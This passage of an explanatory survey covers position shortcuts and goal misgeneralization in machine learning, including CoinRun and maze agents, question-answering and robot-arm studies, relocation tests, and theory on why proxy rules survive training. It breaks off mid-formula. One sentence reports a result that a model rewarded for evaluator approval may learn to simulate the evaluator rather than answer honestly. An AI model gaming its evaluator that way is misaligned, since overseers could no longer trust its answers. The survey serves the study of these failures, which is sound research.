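# Position shortcuts: AI models that go by where something appears instead of what it is

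## What a position shortcut is, and three failures that share the name

A machine-learning model uses a position shortcut when it finds its target by where the target usually appeared during training rather than by what the target is. The shortcut works as long as the target stays in the same place, but when the target moves, the model goes to the old place and fails. Researchers have reported this pattern in game-playing agents, question-answering systems, models that operate a computer from screenshots, and robot arms.

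In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe one case. They trained a video game agent to run through levels full of obstacles and fetch a coin that was always at the far right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

Developers train such an agent rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They usually give a model a large set of examples, the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on those examples score well. Generalization is how the model then behaves on inputs that were not in the training data. The coin agent learned by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error instead of worked examples. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when it succeeds (10 points for reaching the coin, nothing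 for anything else), and the procedure makes the successful behaviour more likely. The reward was correct, but on every training level "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same points, so the reward did not favour either goal over the other.

### Shortcuts, goals and capabilities

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only when the new data differ systematically from the old, while the intended rule still works on such data.

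Their illustration is a position shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, since the network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It went by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once location no longer indicated the shape. Testing on more pictures with the original layout could not have exposed the shortcut. That takes a distinguishing example, a case where the intended rule and the shortcut call for different behaviour. For position, the natural way to make one is a relocation test, which moves the target and keeps everything else as fixed as possible.

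When a system that acts fails after such a move, the failure may be goal misgeneralization or a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues call the coin agent's behaviour goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the system still acts competently but pursues something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, the system stops acting competently. They show the difference in a small grid maze where the goal square never moves during training. If the goal moves afterwards, a misgeneralizing agent walks efficiently to the old, now empty square. An agent that has only memorized a route gets stuck when its starting point changes. Langosco and colleagues then compared how well a goal-seeker and an arbitrary fixed rule would explain each path. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the walk to the empty square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the stuck path.

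*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would quickly bring out the ability. The model need not contain any representation of a goal, as long as its behaviour looks like a good attempt at one. A robot arm that reaches for the spot where an object used to be may have located the object and gone to the old place anyway, or it may be unable to locate the object at all. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but only an arm that could have found the object counts as misgeneralizing its goal under this stricter definition. A relocation test alone can therefore establish that the arm uses a position shortcut, but not whether its goal or its capability went wrong.

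### Three failures called position bias

Much of the literature uses the phrase "position bias", but the phrase covers at least three different failures. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a product of skewed training data. A question-answering model trained on passages whose answers are all in the same sentence position will mostly answer from that position afterwards. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term whenever performance depends heavily on where the right piece of information is in the input. That includes both a preference for certain answer letters and a tendency to miss documents in the middle of a long text.

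The coin agent's failure is return to the training place, in which a model goes to where its target was during training even though the target is now somewhere else. A program that reads invoices could fail the same way if it were trained on one supplier's forms, which have the total in the bottom right corner. Given a second supplier's form, with the total at the top and a telephone number in the bottom right corner, it would enter the telephone number as the amount due.

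A standing preference is a tendency to favour certain positions whether or not the correct answers appeared there in the task's training data. Suppose you ask a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to choose the best of four advertising slogans. It picks option A in half of all trials and keeps doing so when you reorder the slogans, even though nothing in the task ever put the good slogans first.

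A blind zone is a region where accuracy is low even though the target and the instruction are the same as elsewhere. For example, a model that clicks on whatever icon the user names might find the "save" icon nearly everywhere on the screen but miss it in a strip along the right edge. The misses are scattered, with some clicks landing too high, some too low, and some on a neighbouring button.

Accuracy alone will not separate the three failures. Suppose three models, one with each failure, all find the target 95 times in 100 at their best position and 40 times in 100 at their worst. Li and colleagues summarize a language model by the gap between best and worst, which is 55 points for all three. Another common summary, one minus the ratio of worst to best, gives 0.58 for all three. The models differ in where their 60 wrong answers at the worst position went, so a relocation test has to record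 this for each error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do so for robot arms in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by noting where the gripper first closes.

| Failure | Where accuracy is highest | Where the wrong answers land | What happens if training uses a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the training place | At the training place | At the training place | The errors follow the new training place |
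| Standing preference | At the favoured position | At the favoured position | The preference stays, unless the new training overrides it |
| Blind zone | Outside the zone | Scattered | The zone may shift, if a gap in the training data caused it |

The first two rows of the table differ only in the last column. An invoice program that keeps reading the bottom right corner might have learned to do so from the supplier's forms, or it might have favoured that corner before it saw any. Removing the target does not show which, because both a learned position and a standing preference can survive without it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *LIBERO-PRO* that robot arms close on empty air where the object used to be. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a language model that saw the answers to legal questions without the questions chose the last of four options 45% of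 the time and the first 8%. The clean way to decide is to train two copies of a model with the target in different places and see whether the errors differ. Nobody outside the company can do this for a finished commercial model whose training data are private, so the best available evidence is a match between where the errors occur and where such targets usually sit.

A model with a position shortcut may favour a slot or the label attached to that slot, and swapping the labels shows which. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) replaced the letters on a set of images with neutral codes, and the judging model still chose the first image far more often than it would have if its choices were evenly spread.

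Borderline cases are not rare. A standing preference may come from earlier training on other material, and then it differs from a "return" only in which training one counts. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, found both in one experiment. The eight models they turned into search systems, which match documents to queries, started with mild leanings towards the beginning or the end of a text. Further training on documents with the relevant passage in one chosen part pulled all eight towards that part, though traces of the old leanings remained in some. A prompt can do something similar without any training. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the worked examples at the top of each prompt always had the right answer at B, while the right answer to the actual question was elsewhere. The study measured how often the model picked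 B. The position comes from the task's own examples, as in a return, but the model's internal numbers don't change.

*ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the term "blind zones" in work on models that click on screens, tested whether errors inside the zones share a direction. On a scale where 1 means that all errors point the same way, one model scored 0.128 inside its blind zones and 0.247 outside. This is good evidence against a constant drift, such as always clicking a little too far left. It is weaker evidence against a common destination, because errors that converge on one point from all sides also cancel out in the average. A map of the wrong clicks would be more direct evidence. The paper also found that leaving a region out of the training data is enough to produce a weak region there, so a blind zone and a return can both begin with targets that sat in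 too few places. Where the wrong clicks land should still distinguish the two.

### What counts as a place

"Place" here means a position within the input or the environment, such as a slot in a list, a sentence in a passage, a point on a screen or a table, or the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish agents that learn to go to a location, such as the upper right corner of a maze, from agents that learn to go in a direction, such as right. Both kinds of agent take position shortcuts because they go by where something is instead of what it is.

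The hospital or country that supplied the data is not a place in this sense. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied how well networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays carry over between hospital systems. In Geirhos and colleagues' retelling, the model had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and did reasonably well by combining that with how common pneumonia was there. This is a shortcut, and it involves where a patient was scanned, but the model used the scan's appearance. A relocation test would not be possible either. In brain imaging, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses "site" for the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited, taken together, and a researcher cannot change the site while holding the rest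 fixed.

Relying on the background is also different from a position shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognize cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because the surroundings have changed. Moving the cow from the left to the right of the same meadow would test for a position shortcut.

### What a useful category would have to predict

Any cue correlated with the target can become a shortcut, including colour, texture and background, so one could accept the definitions so far and still doubt that position deserves its own category. Langosco and colleagues defend goal misgeneralization as a natural category on the grounds that it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. The category of position shortcuts should meet a similar standard, by helping us predict things that the broader label does not.

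*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives the broader label an exact form. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer $y$ that the core part lacks, and in use it carries none:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(use)}.$$

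Under this definition, shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part. The coin game does not fit, because the agent relied on the end of the level even though reaching the coin completely determines the reward and the end of the level adds no information. A definition that requires extra information therefore excludes the purest position shortcuts, in which the target never moved. A looser definition, "any cue that goes along with the target", includes them but doesn't explain why the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of the coin.

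A category would first have to predict which cue a model learns when several would do. The broader account has made progress on this without mentioning position. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). When predictivity was equal, their networks relied more on the more available cue, and a large enough advantage in availability could make them rely more on a less predictive one. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made several cues perfectly predictive at once, and on their pictures of simple shapes all three types of network they tried relied on colour over the other cues. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026)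 reports that a cue's influence depends on how reliable it is while the model's rule is still forming. To add to this, an account of position would have to predict when position is easy to extract. There are hints that it could. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken the star-and-moon shortcut. However, one of the eight models that Yu and colleagues trained has no explicit encoding of word position, and it followed the training place like the rest.

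The category would also have to help predict what a model does after the target is moved. If we know only that a model relies on some correlated cue, we can predict a drop in accuracy, but if we know the cue is position, we can predict before the test which location the model will choose. Much of this advantage comes from naming the cue, and would come from naming other cues too. Someone who knows that a network relies on texture can predict that it will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. The category has to add transfer between fields, so that results on games or question answering help to forecast which robot arms will return to the old spot, how often, and which will just fumble.

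Last, it would have to predict which repair works. The repair that follows from the broader label is to break the correlation between cue and target, which for position means spreading the targets around. Yu and colleagues did this and reduced their models' sensitivity to position by 56–87%. They had also predicted, among other things, that if position had become a shortcut, reversing the skew would reverse the bias and balancing it would flatten performance across positions. These predictions are a good test of whether a model has learned a shortcut but a poor test of whether position is special, since one would expect the same of texture or colour. A prediction specific to position would cover how many moved targets are enough, or whether the repair lasts through later training on skewed data. It would also have to match the repair to the failure. Spreading targets evenly in training should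 fix a return, but a standing preference that never depended on the task's data may require shuffling the options at the time of use, and a blind zone may require extra examples in the weak region.

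## Training experiments in games: agents that go where the target used to be

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun, the game with the coin at the end of the level, to test whether agents could handle levels they had never played. Their program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels. The character always starts at the far left, and the level ends when it touches an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and agents trained on 16,000 still did noticeably worse.

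However, the new levels came from the same generator, so their coins were also at the far right. Testing on them could show whether an agent had memorized particular levels, but not whether it was looking for the coin or simply running right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two behaviors by putting the coin at a random reachable spot in the test levels.

Their agents saw only the pixels of the game screen. Each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. On the test levels, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles on their way past the coin. The result held across several random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting numbers and its practice levels.

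Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, each with randomly placed coins in a different share of its training levels. Random placement in 2% of levels (2,000 of 100,000) was enough to make the agents miss far fewer coins, and larger shares reduced the misses further. The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents separately, as capability failures. Only the placement of the coins differed between these agents, so it must have caused the difference in behaviour.

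### How often an agent gets the coin by accident

An agent heading for the far end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on the same number of levels and for the same number of steps as in the original experiment, it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That success rate means little unless we know how often an agent that ignored the coin would get it. Retellings of the experiment tend to be blunt, and a reader could easily conclude from them that the agent rarely gets the coin. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, the agent "ignores the coin" and goes to the end regardless.

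Langosco and colleagues estimated this by counting how often the agent would have touched the coin if it had been invisible. Even the agent trained with the coin always in the same place missed it less often than this baseline predicted. The sight of the coin may have attracted the agent slightly. The difference could also come from their measure of goal misgeneralization, which counts only runs in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. Runs in which the agent dies on the way would lower the measure even if the agent ignored the coin, and how much this matters depends on how the baseline treats such deaths.

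Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no sign that the agent was attracted to the coin. Over 1,000 episodes per condition, their fixed-coin agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The discrepancy between the two results is small and might be due to variation between individual training runs. In both experiments, fixed-coin agents collected most of their coins by accident.

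Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline, a scripted player that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. This gap is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because the trained agent is also better at staying alive. The invisible-coin baseline avoids this problem by keeping the agent's skill constant and removing only the coin. In one recorded level, the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in plain view behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores look quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues, and that a member of the Langosco group confirmed the difference in baselines.

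Even a player with no skill often reaches the coin. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested a player that presses buttons at random on ProcGen, the collection of games that now includes CoinRun. With the coin in its usual place, the random player averaged 3.28 points out of 10, which means it reached the coin in about a third of levels. The benchmark's designers had set their own minimum for CoinRun at 5 points, the score of an agent that trained with its view of the game masked and still reached the coin in half the levels.

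Keshari also found that scores depend on how the tester turns the network's output into actions. The network gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. The same CoinRun agents scored 5.72 under the first rule and 3.57 under the second, and the lower score was not distinguishable from random play. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the two rules should differ less for an agent that puts most of its probability on one action. The choice still matters for a relocation test, because the same agent could look competent under one rule, and so be a candidate for goal misgeneralization, but look incapable under the other.

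So "ignores the coin" describes the agent's aim fairly, but it could wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't collect the coin. The baseline also affects how impressive a repair looks. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary repair method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen goal as its reward.

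This agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of both goals without asking anyone, reached 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than four-fold improvement because it is 16.20 points above the scripted player, while the standard agent is only 3.63 points above. If the scripted player matched the standard agent's skill, the standard agent's lead might shrink to almost nothing and the ratio could become arbitrarily large. The first agent's 12.57-point lead over the standard agent doesn't depend on the scripted player and is a real gain. However, the method needed access to levels with moved coins before the test, and outsiders cannot check which of its steps produced the gain.

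### Moving right or going to the wall

An agent that runs to the end of every level may have learned to go to a location or to go in a direction. Langosco and colleagues call these goals a location proxy and a directional proxy, where a proxy is a goal that correlates with the intended one during training. Moving the coin does not show which one the agent learned, because both lead it to the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore examined what the network had learned about the wall.

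Their network has two parts, an actor that chooses the next action and a critic that estimates from the current screen how much reward is still to come. This estimate is used in training to measure whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels influenced the estimate most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin in this map, but they caution that the coin might still have mattered somewhat. The first test is better evidence because it varies the coin directly.

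The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with a place. To test whether the actor was heading for the same place, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's valuation, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training.

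One training run had thus produced a location proxy in the critic and a directional proxy in the actor. These proxies would lead an agent to different places if a designer made the levels longer. An agent that had learned the location of the old end would stop there, while one that had learned to move right would keep going. The result with the passable wall also shows why it is risky to infer an agent's goal from its internal reward estimates, since here they pointed to a goal that the agent did not pursue.

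In a second game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The original version puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it afterwards, the mouse still went to the corner, behaving as if location were a proxy for the cheese. They did not repeat the passable-wall test, so the mouse may have learned only to go up and right. This is less plausible than in CoinRun, because the way to a corner of a maze often leads down or left for a while, and a mouse that never turned back would get stuck in dead ends.

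### Competence at the wrong goal

All these readings assume that the agent is pursuing something. The comparison that Langosco and colleagues made in their grid maze, between a goal-seeker (the "agent") and a fixed rule (the "device"), turns this assumption into a formula. For a path $\tau$, the agent explanation covers every reward $R$ that the system might be acting to collect, and the device explanation covers every rule $d$ from observations to actions. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by how plausible each one is beforehand ($\eta$):

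$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths.

The grid maze is only a modest check of this definition, because Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths themselves instead of using a trained network. The misgeneralizing path was the shortest route from a random start to the old goal. The formula classifies these clear cases correctly, but nobody applied it to the CoinRun agent, which was judged to be goal-directed by watching it play. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments and that it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible.

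### How many targets have to move, and how far

Moving 2% of the coins made a large difference in CoinRun, but this figure does not carry over to other games. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at mazes with cheese in arbitrary places, but they kept using location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

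Shah and colleagues also varied coin placement in CoinRun and got a much more encouraging result. When they spread the training coins evenly over the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

In the most detailed replication, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a new maze game with the cheese usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until the share was around 10%. With training methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, 1% or less was enough to get the mouse to go to the cheese.

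| Experiment | Training levels with a moved target | Where the target could go | Result when the target could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | 2% | Any reachable spot | Far fewer missed coins |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | Nearly all | The last 20% of the level | The agent collected coins anywhere |
| Langosco and colleagues, maze | All but a few | A region around the corner | Reliance on location until the region was quite large |
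| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, maze | 0.001% to 10% | Anywhere in the maze | Reliance on the corner until about 10% |

The table mixes two quantities, the share of targets that move and the distance they can move, and more of one does not simply make up for less of the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied both, confining the moved cheese to a square around the corner and enlarging the square until it covered the whole maze. Standard training did badly at every size of the square when moved cheese was too rare.

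The opposite case, in which nearly every target moves but only a little, is harder to explain. In a maze, a rule such as "go to the corner, then look for cheese nearby" still works when the region is small, which may be why agents still tended to go to the corner. CoinRun agents apparently did not keep a similar rule, perhaps because running right carries an agent past a coin it has missed, so it has to pay attention to the coin before it reaches the end. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

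Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2%, so the threshold in CoinRun could be below 2%. It would be a mistake to treat 2% or 10% as a recommended share for other systems.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped where their agents succeeded. They placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, keeping the walls and starting point the same. Agents trained with a larger share of moved cheese found it in a larger part of the maze. An average success rate can hide this pattern, because an agent that succeeds in half of all positions may be reliable in one region and usually fail in another. The maps come from one trained agent per condition, so their exact outlines may be partly due to chance.

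In about 7% of the levels with moved cheese, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no agent could succeed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use the scores of agents trained only on moved-cheese levels as the standard for what is achievable.

### The same failure without a positional cue

In CoinRun and the first maze, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues built another maze in which the training goal, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random spot, so place could not mislead the agent. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random spots, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. If the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines, this would be goal misgeneralization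 that position did not cause.

Later work has made it doubtful that such agents prefer colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects, which cut an agent's training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. They also borrowed the idea of an invisible target, and found that an agent heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of runs. They therefore count choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

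Most of their first 100 agents, which had trained on a yellow line, still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many chose it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store colour. Yellow is stored as a red and a green component, which the network receives as separate grids of numbers, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. Which one it uses seems arbitrary and can change with the random seed. This explanation fits the results well but not perfectly, as each agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

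In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to find objects with particular colours and shapes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then had the agents choose between objects in 276 pairs. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the earlier maze experiments found. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. The difference may come from the objects, because Brown and Young's training goals were black, red or blue, and never yellow, the colour that two components share. They used one type of network and one seed per agent, so their study doesn't show how much of the pattern would survive retraining.

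Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. They did not vary position, but if a preference for position persists in the same way, an agent first trained with the coin at the end might still tend to go right after a second stage with coins elsewhere. Moving the targets late in training would then work less well than moving them from the start.

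Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games allow a more direct comparison between position and other cues. Besides the maze with cheese in the corner, they built one in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, and one in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. In most training levels of the third game, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent can do well by gathering keys. Standard training needed about 1% distinguishing levels to overcome the dish shortcut, and about 10% to overcome either the keys or the corner.

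The threshold for the dish also depended on how prominently it appeared in the agent's input, which contained six copies of the dish's location and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare, but with extra copies, agents given standard training were much more prone to misgeneralize. This fits Hermann and colleagues' account, in which networks rely more on cues that are easy to extract. It is evidence that a general theory of available cues can explain part of what happens in these games, and gives some reason to doubt that position needs its own theory.

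### How common the failure is

The researchers chose the cues in nearly all of these games, usually because they expected them to mislead the agents. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice. In the maze, for example, Langosco and colleagues had to always put the cheese in the corner before the mouse could learn to go there.

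CoinRun is a partial exception. The original benchmark by Cobbe and colleagues already placed the coin at the far right, and it was not designed to mislead the agent about its goal. Anyone who trained an agent on the unmodified game used the same ambiguous levels. The agent could therefore learn the shortcut from an ordinary research tool, although researchers had to alter the test deliberately to reveal it. But CoinRun is a single case that became well known because the agent failed, so it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are.

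Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how common goal misgeneralization is by listing the features that never change during training, varying each one in a test, and counting what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. This would require many training runs per feature, because rare outcomes can depend on the random seed alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the seed, and only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

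## Theory: how rare counterexamples let a position rule survive training

Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what CoinRun agents did, but the mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze still ran to the corner after training with the cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels. Based on the length of its training, it had seen roughly 15,000 levels where going to the corner earned no reward. Their paper includes a short theoretical explanation of how a rule can survive so many counterexamples. Standard training optimizes average performance over all levels, and rare failures barely change that average.

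### What a position rule costs

A level, written $\theta$, is one complete layout of walls, cheese and starting point, and a policy $\pi$ is an agent's rule for choosing actions. The true goal $R$ gives a reward for reaching the cheese. The proxy goal $\tilde R$ gives a reward for reaching the top left corner. No agent trains on the proxy reward, which only serves to describe what a mistaken agent seems to pursue. The expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward a policy collects on average in a level, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy for that level:

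$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In the corner maze, the cheese is worth 1 on the first step and loses 0.1% of its value with each further step. A mouse that takes 40 steps to reach cheese 20 steps away has a regret of about 0.02, while one that never reaches it has a regret of 0.98.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. The definition says "at least one" because different policies can pursue the corner equally well. One mouse might stay there until time runs out, while another goes on to find the cheese. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, when people use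 the agent. The rest are non-distinguishing.

### Why the position rule passes as near-optimal

No real training run reaches the exact maximum average return, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that training ends with a policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. According to their first theorem, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of these near-optimal policies pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment.

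The proof constructs this policy, which we can call $\pi_{\text{pos}}$. In every level it does what is best for the proxy, and in distinguishing levels it picks a way of doing so that costs more than $C$. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*$ be the average return of a policy that is optimal everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels, $\pi_{\text{pos}}$ matches the optimum by definition. In distinguishing levels, the worst it can do is earn 0 where the optimum earns 1. Since these levels are a share $\alpha$ of training,

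$$V^R(\pi_{\text{pos}};\text{training})\;\ge\;V^*(\text{training})-\alpha\;\ge\;V^*(\text{training})-\varepsilon .$$

In deployment the policy loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels, so

$$V^R(\pi_{\text{pos}};\text{deployment})\;<\;V^*(\text{deployment})-\beta C .$$

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels ($\alpha=0.01$) and 90% of deployment levels ($\beta=0.9$). Suppose also that training stops within 0.02 of the best average score ($\varepsilon=0.02$), and that ignoring the moved cheese lowers the score by more than half a point ($C=0.5$). The position rule then loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance, and more than $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ in deployment. In the corner maze, an otherwise perfect mouse that wasted ten steps in every level would also lose about 0.01, so the training score alone could not distinguish it from a mouse that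 ignores cheese.

If distinguishing levels are of the same kind in training and deployment, and the position rule loses $L$ on an average distinguishing level, then its average loss over all levels is $\alpha L$ in training and $\beta L$ in deployment. The loss grows by a factor of $\beta/\alpha$, which is 90 in the example. The same reasoning applies outside mazes. In question answering, $\alpha$ would be the share of training passages whose answer is outside its usual sentence.

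The theorem shows that a position rule can survive training, but not that it will, because some of the near-optimal policies do go to the cheese. A designer also can't use it to work out how many targets to move, because that requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which can only be inferred after a threshold has been observed. A rougher prediction can be tested, which is that longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$, so that rarer counterexamples are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this in their second maze, where the cheese usually sits on a dish. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1% of levels, the agent gradually stopped chasing the dish as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. When they were apart in a smaller share of levels, extending training to 1.5 billion steps brought diminishing returns.

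*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that regret, the shortfall from the optimum, cannot distinguish a mediocre outcome from a catastrophic one. It proposes comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. A mouse with a regret of 0.45 still fetches some cheese that would otherwise have stayed in the maze, while a robot arm with the same regret might leave things worse than if there were no robot.

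### What decides when the data do not

If the target never moves, $\alpha$ is 0 and the position rule is exactly optimal in training, so even a perfect training procedure with unlimited time could produce it. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" fit the data equally well, so the outcome depends on the model's inductive biases, which come from things like the network's design, its initial weights and the format of its input. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar result about honesty. A model that earns reward when an evaluator approves of its answers may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training.

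These preferences are partly predictable. Brown and Young had maze agents choose between pairs of objects that the training rewards did not rank. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. They also built a small model that simulates how an agent's valuation of each feature changes during training, and it predicted the choices well from the training history alone. Predicting a preference for a position would require new experiments.

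Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a reason to expect the position rule to come first. They simplified the corner maze to an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In one typical run, the cheese was placed at random in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then took a shortest path to the corner, going through the cheese if one of those paths allowed it, and later learned to go directly to the cheese. It stayed at each stage for a long time and then changed abruptly. So a position rule appeared even though the cheese was placed at random in most training episodes. An observer who stopped the run at the second stage would have found goal misgeneralization.

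Elliott and colleagues explain the order as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, is low when many settings of the network's internal numbers near the one it has reached would work about equally well. Over 25 agents it averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. They prove that, after $n$ episodes, an idealized learner can still prefer a simpler policy with more regret to a better one roughly as long as

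$$\delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G ,$$

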